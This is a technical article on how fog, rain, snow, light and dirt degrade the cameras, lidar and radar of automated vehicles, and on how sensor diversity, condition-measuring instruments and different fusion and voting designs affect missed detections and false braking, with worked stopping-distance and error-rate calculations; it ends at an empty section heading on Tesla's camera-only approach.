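# Sensor diversity and condition-measuring hardware as safeguards against perception failures in automated driving

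## How a sensing limit becomes a hazard

Automated vehicles steer and brake using sensors, chiefly cameras, lidar and radar, and software that turns the sensor data into a picture of the road. Perception fails when that picture omits an obstacle, shows it too late, or includes one that does not exist. Fog, low sun, snow and dirt are familiar causes, and each can cause a failure without damaging any equipment.

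Engineers commonly propose two hardware remedies. Sensor diversity means fitting sensors that work on different physical principles, so that one condition is less likely to defeat them all. Condition-measuring hardware is an instrument on the vehicle or by the road that measures fog, visibility, rain or road wetness. It does not detect obstacles, but its readings can prompt the vehicle to slow down or stop. A better detection score does not necessarily mean fewer crashes, because there are other steps between a sensing limit and a collision.

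### What the sensors measure, and who else is watching

A camera records incoming light, and software picks out lane markings, vehicles and people from the image. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, a study for the US road-safety regulator, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) note that a single camera does not reliably give the distance to an object, while a stereo pair does better. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. Each return gives a point in space, and many thousands of these points form a "point cloud", a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings. Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance, direction and speed, but shows its shape in far less detail than lidar.

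Highly automated vehicles typically carry at least one sensor of each type (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*). Sensor fusion software combines their data into a list of surrounding objects, which the vehicle's path planner then uses. The list can omit a real object (a missed detection) or include one that isn't there (a false detection).

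How much such an error matters depends on whether a person is also watching the road. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) sets out the usual levels of driving automation. At Levels 1 and 2, which cover driver assistance, the car may steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in when something goes wrong. A Level 2 driver may well notice the lorry that the car has missed. Automated driving begins at Level 3, where the system monitors the road and a person need only be ready to take over. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a passenger to notice the lorry or take over, but it operates only inside its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. Level 5 has no such limits.

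### A working sensor that cannot see

Car makers have an older standard, ISO 26262, for faults such as a failed chip, a broken connection or a programming error. It rests on the assumption that a system is safe if it works as specified. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) calls this approach "inward looking" and contrasts it with limits that come from outside, such as direct sunlight in a camera or radar "ghosts", echoes that look like objects. In an example from Becker and colleagues, a highway system is inside its ODD, in good weather, when it meets a stretch of road where the glare exceeds what its front camera can handle, even though no part is broken.

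Such cases fall under safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448. ISO defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by inadequacies in a system's specification or performance. The standard's second edition was a working draft in July 2026, so the 2022 definitions are still in force.

A perception limitation (ISO's wider term is "performance insufficiency") is a limit on what the sensors and their software can detect or recognise, even when they work as designed. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scene that activates such a limitation and so sets off a reaction leading to a hazard. Heavy fog is therefore a triggering condition only for a particular vehicle, with particular sensors, at a particular speed. ISO has engineers call it a "potential" triggering condition until they have established that it can set off the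 reaction.

ISO also distinguishes single-point insufficiencies, which can lead to hazardous behaviour on their own, from multiple-point insufficiencies, which do so only in combination. A second type of sensor is meant to turn the first kind into the second. Glare can lead directly to hazardous behaviour in a car that relies on one camera, but if a radar can also trigger the brakes, the camera and the radar must both fall short for the hazard to occur. Under ISO's definition, a single condition can activate both insufficiencies at once, in which case the second sensor adds very little protection.

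### From fog to collision

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes the causal chain behind ISO 21448 in more detail than the standard does. Suppose a car approaches a stopped lorry in fog. The fog and the lorry together form the triggering condition. They activate a perception limitation, such as an object detector's loss of accuracy in poor visibility, and the detector misses the lorry. The planning software receives no report of an obstacle, so it does not command braking, which is the hazardous behaviour. Harm follows if the lorry stays in the lane and nobody intervenes.

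The danger of a missed detection depends largely on timing. A car can make up for a single missed frame by braking slightly harder afterwards, but if misses persist through the approach, braking can eventually no longer prevent a collision. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore propose specifying dangerous patterns of error, such as the total time for which the detector loses an obstacle during an approach, whether in one stretch or several. At 50 km/h a car covers nearly 14 m every second, so detecting an obstacle a second late in effect shortens the detector's range by that distance.

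How much range does a vehicle need? Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, work this out for the emergency brake of SPIDER, a robot vehicle that serves as a test platform. Four lidars, one at each corner, feed a map of nearby objects, and the brake comes on when an object enters a danger zone ahead. The scenario is about as simple as driving gets: a one-way road, clear weather, dry asphalt and one stationary object in the robot's path. The size of the danger zone comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published model of safe distances, which they adapt to an obstacle that does not move:

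d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2·b)

Here d is the minimum distance at which the vehicle can still stop in time, v its speed, t its response time, a its maximum possible acceleration during that time, and b the braking deceleration it can reliably achieve. The first two terms give the distance covered before braking begins, pessimistically assuming that the vehicle is still accelerating. The last term gives the braking distance from the higher speed reached by then.

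Expósito Jiménez and colleagues assume that a vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 1 s response time and then brakes at 5 m/s². At their speed of 50 km/h, it travels 14.9 m before braking and 25.2 m while braking, about 40 m in all. At 130 km/h, the top speed that Becker and colleagues cite for highway systems, the same assumptions give 37.1 m and 145.2 m, or about 182 m. The total distance is 4.5 times as long at 2.6 times the speed because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

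The late-stop hazard arises when perception range falls below this distance. Even a modest shortfall leads to a high impact speed, because a braking vehicle loses most of its speed in the last few metres. On the same assumptions, a vehicle at 50 km/h that detects the object at 30 m instead of 40 m hits it at about 36 km/h. A vehicle at 130 km/h with 100 m of range hits it at about 103 km/h.

In the analysis by Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, heavy rain also wets the asphalt and lengthens the stopping distance. Adding obstacle sensors does not shorten it. If the available braking fell by half, to 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance would increase from 40 m to 65 m.

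Because the formula is pessimistic, a sensing range below d reduces the safety margin but does not make a crash certain. In a follow-up study, *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024) simulated a vehicle with a top speed of 80 km/h and deleted all lidar points beyond a chosen distance. With their settings the formula requires about 81 m, but they recorded no collisions with the range cut to 60 m or 45 m. At 30 m the collision rate was 0.66, and at 20 m the vehicle crashed every time. In these simulations, the shortfall was therefore harmless at 45 m, but losing another 15 m made a crash probable. A remedy that adds 15 m of range could help greatly or not at all, depending on the starting range.

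### Braking for nothing

A false detection starts a different chain of events. In ISO's example of a "triggering condition", an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The danger then comes from traffic behind. Czarnecki and Kuwajima list unintended hard braking among the hazardous behaviours of an automated speed control, with a rear-end collision as the hazard.

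Fog can also cause needless braking, because lidars may register its droplets as objects. In the SPIDER analysis, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues link this error to heavy fog and late stops to heavy snow, which shortens the lidars' range. They rate needless braking as less severe than a late stop, but heavy fog as more frequent than heavy snow. However, their scenario contains only the robot and a stationary object. On a busy road, the severity of needless braking would depend on how closely the driver behind was following.

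In their 2024 simulations, Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the lidar's point cloud. At a noise density of 0.30 per cent, no hazardous behaviour occurred. From 0.75 per cent upwards, every run produced hazardous behaviour, but collisions occurred only at the highest density, 5.97 per cent. Someone who counted only collisions would have judged the system safe at noise levels where every run was hazardous.

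### Two remedies for one shortfall

SPIDER's four lidars cover one another, so that at least two of them see every point around the robot. This is redundancy, having more than one means of doing the same job, and it protects the robot if one lidar breaks. It is not diversity. All four use the same principle, and snow that shortens the range of one will shorten the range of the others. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the range loss in heavy snow as a limitation of the chosen sensor technology and suggest adding radar. (They call that "redundance" as well, though a radar beside a lidar is a case of diversity.)

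The paper's section on safety measures suggests that engineers could address a loss of range in bad weather with diverse sensor technologies that are less affected by the problem, or with "an external hardware" that measures the triggering condition itself, such as the fog level. The paper describes a method of analysis and reports no test of either remedy. It leaves the comparison of lidar-and-radar and lidar-radar-camera set-ups to later research. The 2024 follow-up reports results on shortened range and added noise but does not make that comparison either. Becker and colleagues offer 126 example measures, including a cross-check of camera detections against radar, but ran no simulation or test. Some of these measures state a goal more than a way to reach it, such as having the camera operate in all weather, including fog.

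Sensor diversity is meant to preserve the vehicle's perception range, while a fog instrument detects when that range has shrunk so that the vehicle can shorten its stopping distance. If the lidar's range drops to 30 m but a radar still detects the obstacle at 100 m, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h still has the 40 m it needs to stop. The fog instrument does not restore any range, so it helps only if the vehicle responds to the reading, usually by slowing down until it can stop within the distance it can still perceive.

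Sensor diversity fails as a safeguard when one condition degrades both sensors, or when the software discards the reading from the sensor that was right. A fog instrument has a different weakness, because a visibility figure alone does not show whether the robot is in danger. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues count fog as heavy when visibility is below 200 m, which is five times the distance their robot needs at 50 km/h. Whether the robot is in danger at that reading depends on how far its lidars reach in such fog.

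### The risk that remains

ISO 21448 also allows designers to restrict the system instead of improving it, for instance by excluding heavy snow from the ODD. This gives condition-measuring hardware a second use, because a Level 4 vehicle that may not drive in heavy snow must be able to detect it. Becker and colleagues point out that such limits are weak at Level 3, where the driver may not know or understand them, and conclude that the system itself must judge whether it is inside its ODD.

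Some risk remains after all the measures are in place, and this residual risk has a known and an unknown part. Fog is a known condition that engineers can test for. For unknown conditions, ISO 21448 offers a non-exhaustive list of factors to consider but no concrete method for finding new ones, as Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) observe in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*. The industry experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed thought it unlikely that anyone would ever identify every unknown unsafe scenario. Diverse sensors may give some protection against unforeseen conditions, because a camera and a radar need not share the same weakness, whereas a fog instrument helps only with fog.

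For the known part, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues treat risk as a function of severity and probability of occurrence. They warn that the probabilities are hard to obtain because they differ between countries and the data may not be public. In the 2024 follow-up, the vehicle crashed every time at perception ranges of both 15 m and 20 m, but 20 m has the highest risk value because the calculation treats the shorter range as rarer. The probabilities fall by the same factor, about 2.7, at every step, which suggests that they come from an assumed mathematical curve rather than weather records, and a different curve could change the ranking.

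Designers also need a rule for when to stop reducing risk. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues adopt the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this principle, zero risk may be unattainable, so designers reduce risk until further reduction is impossible or not worth the effort. ISO lists ALARP as one possible acceptance criterion, alongside numerical ones such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. Applying ALARP to a radar or a fog instrument requires figures for the device's cost and the risk it removes, but neither the 2022 analysis nor the 2024 simulations provide the risk figure.

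## What weather, light and dirt do to cameras, lidar and radar

The missed detection in the chain from fog to collision described earlier happens in stages, which Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) trace in *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*. A weakened or distorted signal produces poor raw data, the data lack the edges, shapes or clusters of points that software uses to recognise an object, and the software then gets the object wrong. The process can stop at any stage. The researchers tested 20 suspected triggering conditions in the field on a Level 3 road sweeper, and eight led to risky behaviour.

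How much signal a sensor loses depends largely on its wavelength relative to the size of the droplets or flakes in the way, and on how far the signal travels through them.

### Visibility as a number

The standard measure of visibility is the meteorological optical range (MOR), the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength. In uniform fog, light fades exponentially. After d metres the share that remains is exp(−σd), where σ is the extinction coefficient, the rate per metre at which droplets scatter or absorb the light. Setting that share to 5% at a distance of one MOR gives

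σ = ln(20) / MOR ≈ 3 / MOR

An MOR of 100 m therefore means σ = 0.03 per metre. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a large set of simulated driving scenes, uses this relation to set three fog densities, with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m.

Not every published visibility is on this scale. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (Srivastav and Mandal, 2023) uses a fog formula that gives a coefficient of about 3.9 divided by the visibility, which implies a threshold of 2% instead of 5%. Two fog tests that both report a visibility of 100 m can therefore have different fog densities if they use different thresholds. Wavelength has little effect on the formula within the optical range. Going from green light to a 905 nm lidar beam changes the coefficient by about 1%, so a visibility reading describes the fog nearly as well for lidar as for the eye.

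### Cameras

Fog removes some of the light coming from an object and adds scattered light of its own. Panwar and colleagues model each pixel as

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−σd)

where J is the brightness the object would have in clear air, A the brightness of the fog and d the distance. As d grows, a dark lorry and the paler road behind it both drift towards A, and the difference between them shrinks by the factor t. At an MOR of 100 m, a lorry 50 m away keeps 22% of its contrast and one 100 m away keeps 5%.

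The contrast a detector needs depends partly on its training. In the simulated scenes of Panwar and colleagues, a detector trained only on clear images found 62% of the vehicles in clear air, 44% at a visibility of 100 m and 25% at 50 m. The same detector trained on foggy images found 67% at 100 m and 59% at 50 m. Much of the loss therefore came from training without fog. Training on fog would probably help less in real fog, because simulated fog follows the formula exactly and a network can learn to undo it. The scenes also contain no pedestrians or cyclists.

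Darkness is a separate problem, and a test hall in Ingolstadt allowed researchers to vary it independently of the weather. Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, set up a camera, a lidar and a radar on a fixed stand and drove a white compact SUV towards them from 20 m away at 15 to 20 km/h. They repeated the approach in dry air, in fog with a visibility of about 8 m, and in artificial rain of 16 and 98 mm/h, by day and with the hall completely dark. In daylight fog, the camera software's confidence that it saw a vehicle came close to its dry level only at short distances. In the dark it often missed the vehicle altogether, although nearly half of its training images showed night scenes. (No lamp shone on the SUV, which had only its own lights on, so a car with headlights should do better.)

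In their camera results, the contrast of the image as a whole was highest in daylight fog, the condition that hurt daytime detection most. The fog had spread the brightness values of that particular scene over a wider range while hiding the vehicle. A statistic taken over a whole image can therefore move in the opposite direction from the contrast of the object to be detected.

Water, snow and dirt also settle on the lens or the glass in front of it. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) notes that a single drop on the lens can disable a camera of any resolution. Snowflakes melt on the glass and may refreeze as an opaque layer, and snow on the road hides the lane markings. Strong light can leave almost nothing visible to a camera. Cameras with a high dynamic range, which record very bright and very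 dark areas together, largely solve the problem of the sudden change in light at a tunnel exit. Reflections on the inside of the windscreen are harder to deal with, because a flat image gives little sign that the reflected object is not on the road.

### Lidar

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, out to the object and back, so fog multiplies the echo from an object at distance R by exp(−2σR). At an MOR of 100 m, an object at 50 m returns exp(−3), or about 5%, of its clear-air echo. An object at 100 m returns exp(−6), or about 0.25%, because doubling the distance squares the fraction that remains.

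How much fog shortens a lidar's range depends on how much signal the lidar has to spare. In clear air, the echo from an object that fills the beam weakens with the square of distance, and fog adds an exponential loss. A lidar that can just detect such an object at 200 m in clear air would detect it at up to about 48 m at an MOR of 100 m, and about 31 m at an MOR of 50 m. Because the fog loss is exponential, doubling the laser power would add only about 7 m in the 100 m fog. The emergency-braking example in the previous section needed 40 m at 50 km/h, so this lidar's range would be just adequate in the first fog and too short in the second.

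Measurements in a Japanese fog chamber are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues report that lidar detected a person at only 13 m, with very few points, when visibility was 17 m, and at 47 m when visibility was 162 m. Under the formula, both results imply that the lidar would detect the person at between 110 and 130 m in clear air. Two readings are weak support, but the fogs differed almost tenfold in density. The second result is more worrying because many drivers would continue at normal speed with 162 m of visibility, while the lidar's detection range was only 7 m longer than the stopping distance at 50 km/h.

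Outdoor fog is seldom uniform. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a set of lidar recordings, used a fog machine to put patches of real fog between the sensor and target vehicles, and compared the strength of each echo with and without fog. The patches weakened different rays by different amounts, so some rays can return no echo even when the average loss looks tolerable. Parts of a vehicle tended to disappear from the data when the average echo strength over that vehicle fell below 40% of the clear value.

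Fog also produces false echoes. Droplets close to the sensor reflect part of each pulse, and if that reflection is stronger than the weakened echo from a real object, the lidar may report a point in mid-air and miss the object. In the Ingolstadt hall, Sezgin and colleagues saw these points form a ring around the lidar. Ground points in the area of interest fell from about 14,000 in dry air to about 2,000 in fog, partly because the ring stopped rays from reaching the road farther out. Many lidars can be set to report the last echo of each pulse instead of the strongest, and according to Zhang and colleagues, this keeps the results closer to those in clear air as fog thickens.

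Rain degrades lidar less than fog does because raindrops, though much larger than fog droplets, are far more thinly spread. Srivastav and Mandal calculate that even heavy rain causes only modest losses, and consider false points from raindrops the bigger problem. Sezgin and colleagues nevertheless counted only about 8,000 ground points in rain, a decrease they attribute to puddles, which deflect the beam away from the sensor. Water on the lidar's window weakens the signal more than water in the air. Research that Zhang and colleagues review puts the loss from a wet window at 25% to 50% of the signal, with small drops causing the most loss.

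Snow adds solid flakes that lidar may register as obstacles. In tests in Finland and Sweden, snow thrown up by the test car and the car in front left gaps in the point cloud ahead and behind, where a driving system most needs data. Spray from wet roads should have a similar effect, since it puts droplets in the air and a film on the sensor window, but the Ingolstadt tests did not measure it. Temperature also affects lidar. One common model is specified only down to −10 °C, and a swing from −20 to +60 °C can shift measured distances by about a metre.

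Dust on a lidar's window can impair it as much as fog, and the dust remains after the weather clears. An even layer cut one scanner's maximum range by 75%. The same loss would reduce a 200 m range to 50 m.

### Radar

Automotive radar works at around 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 mm. Fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, far too small to scatter radar waves much. But they strongly scatter lidar light, whose wavelength is about a thousandth of a millimetre, close to the size of the smaller droplets.

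Fog weakens radar much less than lidar. Radar loss is measured in decibels (dB), where a loss of 3 dB removes about half the signal and 10 dB removes nine-tenths. Fog with a visibility of 50 m holds about half a gram of water per cubic metre, according to *Impact of atmospheric impairments on mmWave based outdoor communication* (2018). *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) uses a coefficient for 77 GHz radar that gives a loss of 1.6 dB per kilometre in this fog. At that rate, about 93% of the radar signal survives the 200 m round trip to an object 100 m away, compared with about six millionths of the lidar signal. A radar with a range of 200 m in clear air would still reach about 193 m in this fog, while the lidar in the example above reached 31 m.

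Rain affects radar more than fog does because raindrops are millimetres across, close to the radar's wavelength. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) cites US Army measurements from 1988 in which rain affected radar more than any other weather type covered. Using the rain coefficients of Weihmayr and colleagues, a downpour of 25 mm/h weakens radar signals by about 11 dB per kilometre and lidar signals by about 9 dB. For an object at 100 m, that leaves about 59% of the radar echo and 65% of the lidar echo. Zhang and colleagues give a similar 10 dB for radar but 35 dB for lidar, which would make lidar the more affected sensor. Their lidar figure is for visibility below 500 m, not a rain rate, so it describes fog as much as rain. The safer reading is that rain in the air weakens both sensors moderately, and radar slightly more. At 25 mm/h, a radar with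 a 200 m range would still reach about 160 m.

Zhang and colleagues derive a radar loss of about 6 dB per kilometre for snow falling at 10 mm/h, which cuts visibility below 100 m. Wet snow absorbs more of the radar signal than dry snow.

Weihmayr and colleagues checked their model in the same Ingolstadt hall with a dummy pedestrian at eight distances from 3 to 44 m, in rain of 16 and 98 mm/h and in fog with visibilities of 20 and 6 m. For lidar in rain, the original model's results were already close to those of the version they tuned to these measurements. For radar, they corrected the calculated signal strength by a constant factor and left the rain and fog losses unchanged. They counted the dummy as detected when the radar returned one recurring point but required ten from the lidar, which made the radar's criterion easier to meet. A single point may be enough to detect an object but provides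 little information for identifying it.

Sezgin and colleagues found that radar detected the approaching SUV in every condition, though it returned the fewest points in heavy rain. They suspect that water on the radar's cover caused part of the loss. The radar also detected the rain itself, out to about 5 m in light rain and 11 m in heavy rain. Both experiments took place at short range, and a metal car is an easy radar target, so the results are weak evidence about detecting a pedestrian at 80 m in a storm.

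### What radar cannot tell apart

Radar works well in fog and measures distance and speed precisely, but it measures direction too poorly to be relied on alone. Srivastav and Mandal list an angular resolution of 1° for the newest "4D" radars, which also measure height, and 1.5° to 4° for older ones. Lidars achieve 0.1° to 0.2° horizontally. At 100 m, one degree spans about 1.7 m, so even a good radar may merge a pedestrian with the parked car beside them. The pedestrian's echo is also much weaker than the car's, because bodies reflect radio waves less well than large metal surfaces.

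Walls and crash barriers act like mirrors for radar waves 4 mm long. An echo can bounce off one of these surfaces and arrive late from the wrong direction. This effect, called multipath, is one source of radar ghosts. Radars on other vehicles also interfere, because most use the same frequencies.

Radar's most relevant weakness for detecting a stopped lorry in fog is that its software separates objects largely by how fast they approach. A moving car stands out, but a stopped lorry approaches at the same speed as the road surface, the signs and the bridge ahead. In Sezgin and colleagues' data, every stationary object fell into a single cluster at zero speed, and raindrops near the sensor enlarged that cluster. Older radars also do not measure height, which makes it hard to distinguish a lorry in the lane from a gantry overhead. Software that discards stationary echoes to avoid braking for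 gantries may discard the lorry's echo too.

### Thermal and gated cameras

Zhang and colleagues rate the effect of fog as serious for an ordinary camera but minor for two less common types, thermal and gated cameras. A thermal camera records the heat that people and vehicles give off and needs no light. A gated camera sends out pulses of near-infrared light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance is due back, which excludes most of the glow from nearer droplets. Zhang and colleagues rate both as seriously affected by strong light and moderately affected by heavy rain and dirt. Neither therefore replaces radar in the rain, but either could help to recognise a pedestrian whom the radar registers as one faint point.

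### Counting conditions instead of sensors

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems with cameras, lidar and radar by cause, and treats weather and dirt as covered by ISO 21448. The table combines its list with ratings from Zhang and colleagues, who used their judgement of the literature to rate effects from 0 (negligible) to 5 (severe). "Affected" marks a condition without a rating, and the last column counts any effect above zero.

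| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Two or more degraded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain (under 4 mm/h) | 3 | 2 | 0 | Yes: camera and lidar |
| Heavy rain (over 25 mm/h) | 4 | 3 | 1 | Yes: all three |
| Fog (visibility under 500 m) | 4 | 4 | 0 | Yes: camera and lidar |
| Dense smoke or mist (under 100 m) | 5 | 5 | 2 | Yes: all three |
| Airborne dust | Affected | Affected | Affected | Yes: all three |
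| Snow | 2–3 | 5 | 2 | Yes: all three |
| Dirt on the cover | 5 | 3 | 2 | Yes: all three |
| Strong light | 5 | 2 | 0 | Yes: camera and lidar |
| Darkness | Affected | No | No | No |
| Interference from other vehicles' sensors | No | Affected | Affected | Yes: lidar and radar |
| Multipath | No | No | Affected | No |

Nine of the eleven conditions degrade at least two sensor types, and eight degrade both camera and lidar. The sources disagree about which of those two suffers more in fog. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) names lidar, while Panwar and colleagues name the camera. The difference hardly matters for a vehicle that carries only cameras and lidars. Fog would seriously affect all ten sensors on a vehicle with eight cameras and two lidars, but a vehicle with only one camera and one radar would still have the radar, which fog barely affects.

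Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, turn this into a design rule for Level 4 vehicles. Engineers should judge redundancy by the capabilities it preserves and the failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors. For each condition in the ODD, they list what the vehicle must still be able to perceive, including after a fault. They reject any set of sensors that falls short, then compare the costs of the rest. The demonstration uses invented parameters for a generic vehicle, so its best result, a 5.55% cost saving, does not carry over to any real vehicle.

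Ferreira and Fallahi's method can give a high score to a set of identical sensors that all fail in the same conditions. Each sensor gets a score q between 0 and 1 for what it contributes in a given condition, and the scores of n sensors are combined as 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ). Suppose fog reduces a camera's score to 0.3. Five such cameras would together score 0.83, although fog that hides a lorry from one hides it from all five. Ferreira and Fallahi warn that the formula does not give a probability and that engineers must model shared degradation separately.

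They also require coverage in each direction, since a vehicle can retain a capability overall but lack it on one side. In Panwar and colleagues' simulated car, the single forward radar covers 120°, and only 43% of the labelled vehicles within range fall inside that arc. In fog, the car would have to detect the rest with its cameras and lidar, which the fog has degraded. Even straight ahead, the radar can fully compensate for those sensors only in tasks it can do alone, such as following a moving car. Whether it can distinguish a pedestrian or a stopped lorry from the background is much less certain.

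## Ways of combining the sensors and the errors each produces

In fog, a vehicle's radar may indicate an obstacle ahead while its camera and lidar indicate an empty lane. The way the software combines these readings determines whether the vehicle brakes. There are three basic designs for combining them, and a vehicle can mix these designs.

### From sensor data to a decision

In the first design, a single neural network takes in the raw data from every sensor. It converts pixels, laser points and radar echoes into internal features, combines those that belong to the same patch of road, and identifies what is there. Weak clues can then add up. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something is blocking the lane, and that a faint outline in the image and a faint radar echo are each six times as likely when something is there as when nothing is. Either clue alone raises the chance to 40%, and the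 two together raise it to 80% if they are independent, so software that brakes at 50% would brake only if it combined them.

Combining sensor data early also means that one bad sensor can corrupt the result. A network trained mostly on clear days may rely heavily on the camera and take a blank, foggy image as evidence of an empty road, even when the radar echo is good. Because the data are already mixed, engineers cannot simply look up which sensor caused the network to miss an object.

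Tesla takes the single-network design furthest, though it relies almost entirely on cameras. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) describes a network that takes in video from eight cameras, along with the car's speed, navigation instructions and sound, and directly outputs steering and acceleration. Elluswamy, who heads the company's AI team, argues that separate stages lose information because they can't easily pass on all the uncertainty in the raw measurements. He also acknowledges that a network reducing about two billion units of input to two outputs can learn spurious correlations.

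In the second design, each sensor has its own detector, which produces its own list of objects. A merging step pairs the entries that seem to describe the same object and decides what to do with the rest. Engineers can see which sensor reported the lorry, but if a fogged camera puts it at 70 m and the radar puts it at 50 m, the software may list two lorries. A radar echo that matches no camera detection is harder to handle, because it could come from a lorry or an overhead gantry. If the software keeps only the radar echoes that a camera confirms, it will remove gantries in clear weather but may also remove the lorry in fog.

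The third design processes each sensor's data separately and combines the results only when deciding whether to brake. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In its simplified example, a radar, a camera and a lidar channel each track objects and request emergency braking if an object in the lane comes too close. The car brakes when at least two of the three request it. To make simultaneous errors less likely, the engineers train the channels on independent datasets.

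When each channel makes its own request, a degraded sensor corrupts only that channel's request, unless the channels share a component. All three channels need a lane estimate, which comes from a camera and map data, but the example neglects errors in it. If glare shifted a shared estimate, all three channels could assign correctly detected objects to the wrong lane.

In BMW's hybrid system, a "comfort channel" that fuses all the sensors does the ordinary driving, and the separate channels override it only when it fails to respond sufficiently. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes another hybrid, with a voter inside the AI perception system and a simpler path without AI as a fallback.

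One sensor can substitute for another only in detecting things that both can detect. *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues, 2020) introduces the term "incomplete redundancy" in discussing sensors whose data only partly overlap. For instance, neither radar nor lidar can detect the colour of a traffic light, so a vote among the three sensors cannot compensate for a camera that has lost sight of the light.

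### What voting does to misses and false alarms

Suppose each channel misses 1% of real obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of cases where the road is clear. Also suppose the channels' errors are independent, which is optimistic for sensors in the same fog.

If either of two channels may brake, the vehicle misses an obstacle only when both miss it, which happens in 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of cases. But a false alarm from either is enough to make it brake, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If both must agree, the two figures swap. Under a two-out-of-three vote, at least two channels must be wrong at once. With an error rate of p in each channel, the chance of that is

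3p² − 2p³

or about 0.03% for misses and false alarms alike.

| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms on a clear road |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Two channels, either may brake | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three channels, any may brake | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| Three channels, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Equal error rates produce far more false alarms than missed obstacles, because the road is usually clear. Suppose that 1,000 of every million decisions involve a real obstacle. The two-out-of-three vote would miss 0.3 obstacles on average and brake needlessly about 300 times. "Either may brake" would miss 0.1 and brake needlessly almost 20,000 times, while "both must agree" would miss 20 and brake needlessly 100 times. The choice of rule therefore depends on how much worse it is to hit an obstacle than to brake needlessly. *The Safety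 Shell* (2023), which compares published channel designs, notes that a design with a single added safety channel able to trigger a fallback is sensitive to false alarms from that channel.

A degraded sensor in effect changes the voting rule. If dirt blinds the camera completely, the lidar and radar must both detect an obstacle before the car brakes, and misses rise from 0.03% to 1.99%. If the camera instead constantly reports an obstacle, either of the other sensors can trigger the brakes, and false alarms rise to 1.99%. Fog weakens the camera and lidar together. If each then misses half of all obstacles while the radar still misses 1%, the vote misses about a quarter of them, because the two weakened sensors can outvote the radar. If any one sensor could trigger the brakes, the system would miss only 0.25%.

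In theory, separate channels also reduce the amount of testing needed. Werling and colleagues give an example in which three sensors encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss zero, one and two of them, respectively. After allowing for the small sample, they estimate miss rates of about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% for the individual sensors and about 1 in 91,000 for a two-out-of-three vote. Engineers would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing the system as a whole.

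In another example, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 operating hours, and the system may fail to react in only one of every two million such encounters. Three channels that each miss 1% would fail about 600 times as often as allowed. Even if their errors were fully independent, each channel could miss no more than about one in 2,450 to meet the limit. The example also assumes that the car monitors extreme weather and responds by handing over to the driver or carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The case for diverse sensors here therefore relies partly on the other remedy, detecting when conditions are too bad to drive.

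### Weights that change with the weather

Software can also give each sensor a weight that changes with the weather. Suppose the camera and the radar each score a possible obstacle from 0 to 1, and the vehicle brakes if the weighted average exceeds 0.5. In clear weather, the camera has a weight of 0.8 and the radar 0.2. In fog, the camera scores a stopped lorry at 0.1 and the radar scores it at 0.9. The clear-weather weights give an average of 0.26, so the vehicle drives on. Swapping the weights raises the average to 0.74, so the vehicle brakes.

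If the software mistakenly swaps the weights on a clear day, and the radar scores a gantry at 0.9 while the camera correctly scores it at 0.1, the average is again 0.74 and the vehicle brakes for the gantry. A wrong weight can therefore cause a missed or false detection even when one sensor is right.

The weights are only as accurate as the estimate of the conditions. In daylight fog in the Ingolstadt hall, software that judged the camera by the contrast of its whole image would have increased the camera's weight when it should have reduced it. An instrument that measures fog could give a better estimate, but it would not detect dirt on the lens.

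### Tesla's case for cameras alone

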